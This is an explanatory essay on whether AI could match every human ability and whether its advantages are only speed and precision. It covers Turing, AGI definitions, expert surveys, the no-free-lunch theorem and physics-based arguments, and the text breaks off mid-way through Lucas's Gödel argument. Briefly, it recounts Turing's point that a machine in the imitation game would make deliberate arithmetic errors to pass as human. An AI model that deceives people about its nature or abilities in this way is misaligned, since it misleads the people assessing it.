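# Could AI do everything humans do, and would it only be faster and more precise?

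## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make computers do things people use their minds for, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or reading an X-ray. A common belief is that computers will come to do whatever humans do, only faster and more precisely. People who build AI systems say similar things. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an audience at the University of Toronto in 2025 that AI would keep improving until it could do "all the things that we can do" (TechRadar, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*). Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, thinks it "possible, maybe even likely" that AI will one day outperform people at almost everything, including physical work (Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI surpassing humans at 'almost everything'*). Elon Musk's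 forecast is narrower but has a much bolder timeline. He expects superhuman performance at anything digital by the end of 2027 (NDTV Profit, *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*).

### Two claims in one sentence

The everyday belief combines two claims. The *matching claim* is that computers could match every human cognitive ability. The *speed-and-precision claim*, which none of these forecasts implies, is that gains in speed and precision alone would account for whatever machines do as well as or better than people. Here, a precise system gives nearly the same result each time it handles the same case, even if that result is wrong, as with a clock that always runs ten minutes fast.

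Either claim could be true while the other is false. A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers almost instantly and gives the same product every time. Speed and precision are its only advantages over a person with a pencil, and it can do almost nothing else that people do. If every machine were like that, it would be true that machines are only faster and more precise than humans, but false that they can do everything humans do.

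Suppose a machine matched people at every cognitive task but used methods that no person uses. The matching claim would be true, but some of the machine's successes might come from its different methods and not from using human methods faster or more steadily. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, allows for this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On Roitblat's account, it has to cover the full range of human problems but need not solve them all as humans do. He gives chess as a small-scale example. Some writers expected that winning at chess would take general intelligence, but the most successful programs worked through a branching tree of moves and countermoves. Schneier on Security (2024) contrasts stock-trading programs, which stand out because they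 are faster than human traders, with chess and Go programs, which win with more sophisticated strategies.

The chess case is open to dispute, because searching a tree of moves also requires great speed. To understand the dispute, one needs to know what a computer does when it runs a program.

### Algorithms, programs and universal computers

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure that leaves nothing to the judgement of whoever carries it out. The British mathematician Alan Turing posed the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One algorithm is to test 51, then 52, and so on. It finds the answer on the thirty-first test, with 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Another algorithm tests only square numbers, because the answer must be one. It tests 64, then finds 81 on the second test. If every test requires the same amount of work,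 someone using the second algorithm finishes before someone who works ten times faster but uses the first.

A *program* is an algorithm in a form that a machine can carry out. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the idea using a "human computer", a clerk who has as much paper as the job needs and must follow a book of fixed rules exactly. A digital computer replaces the paper and the rule book with a store of numbers. One part of the machine carries out individual operations, and another ensures that the instructions are followed in the right order. The instructions are also numbers. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302"; the final 17 is the code for that operation. Other instructions make the next step depend on a result. For example, if position 4505 holds a zero,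 the machine jumps to the instruction in position 6707; otherwise it carries on. Such jumps let a machine repeat a few instructions until some condition holds, as the search for 81 requires.

The program sits in the store, so anyone can change what the machine does by putting a different program there. This makes possible a *universal computer*, a machine that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given the right program and enough time and memory. Turing introduced the underlying notion of computability in a 1936–7 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. By the end of 1945 he had written a design for an electronic machine of this kind. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes the design as the first relatively complete specification of an electronic stored-program computer.

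One machine can imitate many others because many machines move in steps from one definite state to another, and a table can describe such a machine completely. Turing's example is a wheel with three positions, a lever that can hold it still and a lamp that lights in one position. Its table gives the next state for each combination of state and lever setting, and shows whether the lamp is on in each state. A digital computer with this table in its memory can look up every next state and reproduce the wheel's behaviour. It can do the same for any other machine with a table, if its memory is large enough.

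### "Considerations of speed apart"

Turing concluded from this that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design new machines for new computing processes, because one digital computer can do them all, "suitably programmed for each case". He counted even the Analytical Engine among these equivalent machines. Charles Babbage planned this device of wheels and cards in the nineteenth century but never finished it. Turing estimated that it would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer, which was itself slow by the standards of 1950.

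This idea leads easily to the everyday belief. In the same Toronto speech, reported by The Decoder, Sutskever said he expects AI to do everything people do because the brain is a biological computer, so a digital one should be able to do the same things. If the brain is a computer, and computers differ only in speed, then a brain and a machine can differ only in speed.

The middle step of that argument is flawed because Turing's remark compares machines that can each run any program, not the programs themselves. Two identical computers, one running a calculator and the other a chess program, have the same speed but quite different abilities. When Turing restated the question of machine thought in terms of a single computer, he asked whether it would succeed with adequate storage, more speed and an appropriate program. He thought more speed was probably unnecessary, since the parts of existing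 machines that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He considered the problem "mainly one of programming" and, based on his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, estimated that the job would take sixty people fifty years.

The premise about the brain needs a separate argument. Turing accepted that the nervous system does not jump between discrete states, and argued only that a questioner in his imitation game could not use this difference to tell a machine from a person. A stronger thesis, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, proposes that a computer could imitate any physical system, including a brain.

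A subtler argument leads to the same conclusion and bears on the dispute about chess. A clerk with a rule book and unlimited paper and time could carry out any program by hand. So a person could do whatever a computer does, only more slowly and with more mistakes. This makes the speed-and-precision claim true of every digital computer, but only because the person is following the machine's method. Someone who spent centuries working through a chess program on paper would produce its moves without getting any better at chess. The claim is informative only if it compares people thinking in their own ways with machines working in theirs, and then a difference in method counts as a difference beyond speed and precision.

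Turing's paper also shows that speed and precision can keep a machine from matching a person. In its test, the imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In one sample exchange, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the reply is 105621, which is 100 too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing says that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A person who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once by being too slow and inaccurate. Turing granted that this puts machines at a disadvantage in the game, since they might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does".

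### From written rules to trained networks

Turing's sixty programmers would have written every rule by hand, but he preferred to write a simpler program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then teach it. Modern AI is closer to that second plan. A *neural network* is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are loosely analogous to the connections between nerve cells. During training, a procedure runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each parameter slightly according to how much it contributed to the error. After enough repetitions, the network can handle examples that were not in its training data. People write the training procedure and, as Roitblat points out, supply much else, including the data, the network's layout and the measure of success, but they don't write the final parameters. A *language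 model* is a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It produces text one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on what came before. An *agent* is a system, now usually built around a language model, that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It might search for a document, run a program, read the result and choose its next action accordingly.

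As of December 2026, the strongest systems finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, according to measurements by the evaluation nonprofit METR. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Two mathematics groups checked the 17 million lines of computer-readable proof and certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The systems are weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot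 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

All of these systems run on universal computers, so everything Turing said about such machines applies to them, but they are not as exact as the hardware. Turing noted that a learned process never gives a completely certain result, because if it did, it could not be unlearned. A language model may get a long multiplication wrong even though the chips it runs on multiply perfectly. An agent can often avoid this error by using a calculator.

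### From Dartmouth to Kurzweil

The claim that AI could match humans is as old as the field. Turing hoped in 1950 that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1955) and three colleagues proposed a two-month, ten-man study in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of intelligence, including learning, "so precisely" that a machine could simulate it. "Precisely" refers to the description, not the machine's performance, and the conjecture doesn't cover how fast the simulation would run. The group was aiming for a wide range of abilities, with machines that could use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. In a 1958 speech quoted by Roitblat, Herbert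 Simon and Allen Newell likewise predicted machines that could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

Writers took up the question of speed when they asked what would happen after machines matched human intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, observed that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to assume nothing more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Ray Kurzweil's argument, the best-known case for machines overtaking people, involves more than speed. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book on the singularity (his name for a coming period of irreversibly rapid change), Kurzweil (2005) expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then to combine the "traditional strengths" of human minds with those of machines. The human strengths he listed were recognizing subtle patterns, learning from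 experience and language, and trying out possibilities in a mental model. Machines would add exact memory for billions of facts and the ability to repeat a skill, once mastered, "at high speed, at optimal accuracy, and without tiring". Signals in a machine travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times as fast as signals in a brain, which travel at about a hundred metres per second.

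A few years later he stated the conclusion more strongly. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he wrote that once computers reach a level comparable to ours, they "will necessarily soar past it".

Kurzweil's "necessarily" is too strong if it rests on accuracy. He assumes that a machine keeps its old strengths when it acquires human ones, but Turing's point about learned processes counts against that for any ability that comes from training. The machine could still use a calculator and a database, though a human with a laptop has some of that advantage too.

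Kurzweil's actual reason in the 2008 article is better. A person who learns French cannot download it to a friend, but machines could immediately share whatever one of them had learned. Neural networks support his point, because their parameters are numbers, and anyone who has those numbers can run as many copies as the available hardware allows. In 2005 he had already called the fast sharing of knowledge "perhaps most important", and his list of advantages also included machines' ability to pool their memories and redesign themselves without biological limits. That list goes well beyond the view people often cite him for, that machines will be like us but faster and more accurate.

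## What "everything humans do" includes

Amodei's forecast included physical work, while Musk's covered only what people do on a computer. The phrase "everything humans do" has at least four readings, so two people could agree on exactly what a future machine will be able to do and still disagree about whether the phrase describes it.

The *abilities reading* of "everything humans do" covers mental powers such as reasoning, remembering and recognising what is in a picture. The *tasks reading* covers pieces of work whose result somebody can judge, such as a translated letter or a mended tap. The *occupations reading* covers whole jobs. The *human-acts reading* adds acts whose worth depends on a human doing them, such as giving consent, bearing witness, competing in a race or being someone's parent. The matching claim is about cognitive abilities, so it uses the abilities reading. People who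 hold the everyday belief switch between all four readings.

| Reading | A nurse | A judge |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | noticing that a patient's breathing has changed | following a legal argument |
| Tasks | putting a needle in a vein | drafting a judgment |
| Occupations | looking after a ward through a night shift | taking a trial from first hearing to sentence |
| Human acts | keeping a dying patient company | judging a fellow citizen who lives under the same laws |

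### The nurse

Suppose a computer on a hospital ward has every mental ability of a good nurse. It notices when a patient's breathing changes, remembers which drugs shouldn't be combined and suspects that a man who says he is fine is frightened. But it has no hands, so it can't put a needle in a vein. It can do everything a nurse does if "everything" means mental abilities, but not if it means tasks.

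An AI with a good robotic body might manage every item on a list of nursing tasks and still be unable to do the job. On a night shift, two patients may need help at once while a third has wandered off and the doctor isn't answering. Much of the work is deciding what to do first and noticing what nobody put on the list. These could be counted as tasks too, but if the list includes everything a nurse has to do, and fitting it all together over twelve hours, then there is no difference between doing all the tasks and doing the occupation.

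Studies of AI test far less than everything humans do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and had experienced workers judge how well AI did them. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The sample included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the results are good evidence of broad progress on paperwork but don't cover work such as using a needle or staffing a night shift.

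Keeping a dying patient company is a harder case. A robot could hold the patient's hand and say the right things, and some patients wouldn't mind that it was a robot. But if a patient wants another person there, someone who could have gone home and chose to stay, improving the robot wouldn't give them that.

There are other human acts that machines can't perform, for more ordinary reasons. A motorcycle covers 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but it hasn't won the race, because the race is between runners. A camera records a robbery more exactly than a bystander does, but a witness also swears to the account, answers questions about it and risks prison for lying. A robot might feed a child, teach her to read and get up for her at night, but this wouldn't make it her mother, just as it doesn't make a nanny her mother.

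More speed or precision wouldn't help in any of these cases. On the human-acts reading, then, the everyday belief is false and will stay false however good machines become. But we learn nothing from this about what machines can do, because the nanny fails too and nobody thinks she lacks an ability.

### The judge, and the authority to decide

Judging a court case takes legal authority as well as skill. If a machine heard the evidence and wrote, word for word, the judgment that the judge would have written, nobody would go to prison because of it. The judge's text binds people because the law gave her the power to decide the case. When she retires, she loses that power, even though she can still decide cases as well as before.

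A person can also have the authority without the ability. A bad judge's ruling stands until a higher court overturns it.

Since people confer this kind of authority, a parliament could in principle give it to a machine and make the machine's judgments binding. A defendant might still object that a fellow citizen ought to do the judging. That objection belongs to the human-acts reading, and a statute would not answer it, because the machine would still not be a fellow citizen. A machine could therefore have a judge's abilities without the authority, or have both and still not give the defendant judgment by a fellow citizen.

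AI companies argued publicly about such authority in November 2026. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It also cited past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* carried Amodei's response. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood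 by its report.

Amodei's distinction concerns how much authority to give AI. A self-driving car constantly makes life-critical decisions, but people limit its authority and can withdraw it. Ability matters, because it would be foolish to give power to a system that decides badly. But two people could agree that some future system would make better decisions than any minister and still disagree about how much authority it should have. Whether AI will run companies or governments therefore depends partly on what it can do and partly on what people will permit.

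### What the definitions of AGI cover

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" included speed in the definition. In a 1997 article on military technology, Mark Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Common definitions today compare the results that AI and humans achieve, without reference to the brain, but they differ considerably in which results they count.

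OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is closest to the occupations reading, with "most" in place of "all". A system would have to outperform humans, not just match them, but only at most of this work, so it could be useless at nursing and still qualify. In *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out that some uses of intelligence, such as making art, may have no clear economic value. It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical work, though they suspect it doesn't because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

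Morris and colleagues adopt the tasks reading and restrict it to non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They grade systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI performs "at least at the 50th percentile for skilled adult humans on most cognitive tasks", and an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. The two higher levels are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging". They would count a system as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it, because legal and social obstacles to using a system don't change what it can do.

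The abilities reading has its clearest statement in Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Some abilities tend to go together across many people and many tests, and the theory groups them. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it, give each a tenth of the total score and adapt human tests to measure them:

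- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Speed therefore makes up a tenth of general intelligence on this account, and computers don't automatically score well on it. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, earned full marks in mathematics but only three of the ten points for speed. It read, wrote and did simple sums quickly, but was slow with images and sound. It got no points for storing long-term memories. Its total was 57%, but the authors warn against relying on totals, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

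They distinguish AGI from what they call "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The nursing computer without hands shows why, because it could score 100% on their scale without replacing any nurses.

There is a second gap between having the abilities and doing the job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that this definition doesn't make clear whether performance on request is enough. A system might answer every test question it is given but never start anything on its own. OpenAI's definition would exclude such a system because it requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

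The definitions also differ on which humans the machine has to match. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with one well-educated adult, and expressly not with the combined knowledge of all educated adults. Morris and colleagues compare it, for each task, with people who have the relevant skill. Their Competent AGI would have to match the median translator, accountant and programmer at their own work, and do the same across most such fields. No individual human has ever met this "human-level" standard. Some writers think current models qualify as AGI, but not all of them mean that the models pass this test. "Everything humans do" is a still higher standard because it includes the best work of every specialist.

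### How forecasts change with the question

A series of surveys of AI researchers shows by far the largest disagreement over tasks and occupations. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked when machines without human help would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2047, and for all occupations by 2116.

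That is a gap of 69 years between two events that sound almost identical. A job is either one complicated task or a collection of smaller ones, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as acceptability as a juror. If they followed these instructions, neither authority nor human acts can explain the difference. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what does, but they offer some guesses. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last to go. Working through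 examples may have made full automation seem more remote. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or forecast adoption despite the instruction. If so, many of them switched readings without noticing.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and they put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away. Others gave the chance for particular years, and their answers put it 34 years away.

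These answers are poor evidence about dates, and some milestones have already arrived earlier than predicted. The 2023 respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

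The research group AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% dates moved earlier, to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, but were still 56 years apart. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies. Even the newer dates may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though by less than forecasters with strong records in geopolitics.

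People also answer differently when asked about their own jobs. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that over half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff expect faster progress in general, but they also work mostly on computers, and a nurse who expects AI to do less of a nurse's work might be just as well informed. Doing 80% of the work also isn't the same as doing the job if the employer needs a person for the rest.

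### Is human intelligence general at all?

Every definition above treats people as the standard of generality. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thinks this is a mistake, because he considers human intelligence specialised and "general intelligence" an empty notion. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk sided with Hassabis.

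General intelligence, in the sense Hassabis needs for his argument, is the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of task. Universal intelligence, which nobody in the dispute thinks people have, is the ability to do so on every possible task.

The next year, LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He is much better than other people, but he is bad at chess compared with programs that aren't hard to write. Walking across a room is easy for people but has been very hard for machines, so we can't judge how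 simple a task is in itself by how simple it feels to a person.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk reply that the brain is general in the way a universal computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. But being general in this sense doesn't imply being good at anything in particular. The clerk with the paper chess program also has enough time and memory, yet isn't good at chess. An ordinary laptop would count as general before anyone had installed a program on it. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to insist on considering limits on time, memory and attention, because nobody has ever used intelligence without them.

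They are less convincing when they infer that human generality is an illusion. Humans can fail at some tasks, or do them worse than a machine, and still learn a very wide range of others. They practise medicine, plumbing, advanced mathematics and chess, and they wrote the programs that beat Carlsen.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem about search methods, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Wolpert had earlier proved a similar theorem about learning from examples, and that one is easier to illustrate.

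Suppose mushrooms are either red or brown, and either spotted or plain. Each of these four kinds is either edible or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities. A learner finds out whether red spotted, red plain and brown spotted mushrooms are edible, and has to predict whether brown plain ones are.

One learner goes by colour and predicts that the brown plain mushroom will be like the brown spotted one. A contrary learner always predicts the opposite. Whatever the first three mushrooms are, two of the 16 worlds fit them, one in which the fourth is edible and one in which it is poisonous. The colour learner is right in one of these worlds and the contrary learner in the other. Over all 16 worlds, each is right eight times, and so is every other learner. This is a small case of the theorem that, if every possible world counts equally, no method of learning is better than any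 other on cases it hasn't seen.

A learner can therefore succeed only by assuming something about the world, and no learner can be good at literally everything. The number of possible worlds also grows very fast as traits are added. With ten such traits instead of two, there are 1,024 kinds of mushroom and 2<sup>1024</sup> ways to divide them into edible and poisonous, a number with 309 digits. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that universal competence is not a feasible goal.

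The theorem doesn't show that specialists beat generalists on the problems people actually have. A third, flexible learner could check whether colour or spots better explains the first three mushrooms and go by whichever fits. In six of the 16 worlds, a single trait settles what is edible or all the mushrooms are alike. The flexible learner is right in all six, while the colour learner is right in only four, so the specialist has no advantage even where going by colour always works. The flexible learner is right in only two of the other ten worlds, but that matters little if the real world contains regularities, as it seems to.

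The theorem also doesn't count against the claim that AI could match humans. It applies to brains as much as to computers, and human tasks are a tiny, highly patterned part of all possible tasks. If LeCun is right that people are narrow specialists, a machine has fewer abilities to match.

### Adaptability in place of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system has this if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. The researchers would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. Learning speed is different from running speed, which is what people usually mean when they say AI would be faster. A machine that runs a thousand times faster than a brain would still learn more slowly if it needed a million times as much practice.

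The proposal has an advantage over a checklist, since nobody can test a system on every skill, and a system that learns quickly will cope with tasks that no one thought to list. But it has the same problems its authors find in AGI. They reject some definitions because no one could assess them, yet they leave open what makes a task "useful", and "any task humans can do" still covers too many tasks to test.

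The best reply to proponents of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is that they have renamed AGI and made it harder to achieve. In a 2015 definition that Morris and colleagues discuss, Murray Shanahan had already described AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has to cover that range, do better than people throughout it, and also handle tasks beyond it. Any AI that met this standard would be general in Hassabis's sense.

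The remaining disagreement is about how to build such a system. Goldfeder and colleagues expect separate specialists to do better because training a single system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. But they allow that a single system could keep up with the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right one. Some large models already work roughly like this. Even if every skill requires its own specialist program, one universal computer could still have every skill by storing all the programs and running whichever it needs.

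## Could a computer match any human ability in principle?

Whether one universal computer could have every human ability therefore depends on whether a program could exist for each ability. The main argument that such programs could exist comes from physics and doesn't depend on how well current AI performs.

### The argument from physics

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is a physical system.
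2. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can calculate the behaviour of any physical system as accurately as anyone needs.
3. Therefore, some program would make a computer do what a brain does.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School that AGI "must be possible" because some program could emulate, in as much detail as you like, anything that the laws of physics require objects to do. The essay, which predates today's language models, also says that the search for AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. The two claims are consistent, because a program can be possible even if nobody knows how to write it.

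Simulating a brain would resemble simulating the weather. Forecasters store numbers that describe the atmosphere, use physical laws to calculate the numbers for a few minutes later, and repeat. For a brain, the numbers might describe the voltage of each nerve cell and the strength of each connection. If that left out something important, they might describe individual molecules instead. Cameras and microphones would supply the input, and the output would drive a loudspeaker or a robot arm.

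The claim that a computer could match any human ability requires a program to have a brain's abilities, not to predict what one particular brain will do next. A simulated brain would probably drift away from the original because small errors grow, just as weather simulations drift away from the real weather after a week or two. A forecast that puts a storm on the wrong day is wrong, but a simulated doctor's diagnosis can still be right if it is worded differently from the original doctor's.

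The same point answers an objection from Landgrebe and Smith, who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that AGI is impossible. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain couldn't predict the open, changing environment around it. That is true, but human brains can't predict it either, and people still manage.

### Which thesis the argument needs

The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine, which is Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out every *effective method*. Logicians use that term for an algorithm that a person with pencil and paper could finish in a finite number of steps. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church arrived at the thesis independently in 1936. People often cite it to support the premise about computing physical systems, but it is about effective methods, not physical systems.

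There are good reasons to accept this. Church and Turing defined "calculable" in very different ways, yet their definitions cover exactly the same mathematical functions. Turing also argued that a machine can copy every step of a clerk's calculation, because a clerk can distinguish only so many symbols, can see only so much of the page at once and needs only a limited number of states of mind.

None of this shows whether a computer could do what a brain does when it isn't following instructions. For example, a nurse who suspects that a patient is frightened isn't following a set of rules, as far as anyone knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the arguments Church and Turing gave for their thesis offer no support for claims about simulating brains.

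The argument needs a claim about physics, which Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. The claim, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that finite resources could produce. Deutsch pointed out that an ordinary computer couldn't do this if classical physics were true. A classical particle's position can vary continuously, so there are more possible positions than there are finite inputs to a computer, and the computer can't represent all of them exactly. He therefore described a universal *quantum* computer and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. Such a machine could do some jobs much faster than an ordinary computer, but it could compute only the same mathematical functions.

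An argument about human abilities doesn't need perfect simulation, because nerve cells are noisy and a difference much smaller than the noise can't be what makes someone good at chess or French. The Encyclopedia gives a more modest version, the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, which holds that an ordinary universal computer can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. Even this is stronger than the argument requires, since a failure to simulate an evaporating black hole would be no reason to doubt that computers could match a translator. The argument needs only the claim that *an ordinary computer can simulate a human brain closely enough to preserve its abilities*.

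The general principle remains a conjecture. Deutsch compared it in 1985 to the conservation of energy, which no single experiment can refute but which a well-tested theory could refute by contradicting it. He has since written, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, that he proved it in the 1980s. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he gave no proof that his quantum computer could simulate everything, and treats the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis as an open question. One obstacle to a proof, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, is that physicists don't yet have a theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity. This gap matters for black holes but probably not for brains, where gravity is weak and energies are low.

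### Two routes to a human-level machine

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers offers two arguments that people will eventually create human-level AI. Both support the first step of a longer argument for an intelligence explosion.

His *emulation argument* is close to the argument from physics. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. By "emulate" he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He adds that this will happen "before long", by which he means within centuries, unless something such as a war or a decision not to build it prevents it. This conclusion is stronger than the matching claim needs, because it assumes that people will learn enough about brains to copy one, as well as that a computer could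 run the copy.

His *evolutionary argument* is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar much faster. This route doesn't require anyone to understand the brain, but the argument assumes that evolution didn't depend on a miracle, extraordinary luck or a history too complicated to repeat.

A serious worry is that evolution produced human intelligence by luck. Our existence doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve, because nobody would be around to wonder about it on a planet where it hadn't. Perhaps it evolves on one suitable planet in a trillion. That would make it much harder to repeat what evolution did, but unthinking physical processes would still be able to produce human intelligence.

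Chalmers's evolutionary argument has a bigger gap if we want a conclusion about computers. Evolution made brains out of cells, and Chalmers explicitly allows that human-level AI might not be a computer at all. To conclude that a computer could match any human ability, we have to add that a program could do what evolved cells do, which again relies on the premise about computing physical systems.

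### Is the brain only a physical system?

Someone could reject the first premise by holding that people have a non-physical mind or soul. This threatens the claim that a computer could match any human ability only if the non-physical part changes what people say and do in a way no program could reproduce. If consciousness is non-physical but has no effect on behaviour, a computer could still do everything a conscious person does.

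Chalmers's view is useful here because he has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is non-physical, yet he finds little evidence for the stronger claim that non-physical processes affect the brain in ways that nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled, since so little is known about the brain and consciousness. The premise is therefore very plausible but unproven.

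### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to show that no computer could match a human mind uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns *formal systems*, each of which is a set of axioms together with exact rules for deriving further statements. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The argument in Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, goes roughly like this:

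1. Suppose that a machine captures all of a mathematician's reasoning about arithmetic. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that in effect says "F does not prove this sentence".
3. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
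4. That is exactly what G says, so G is true, and the mathematician can see that it is.
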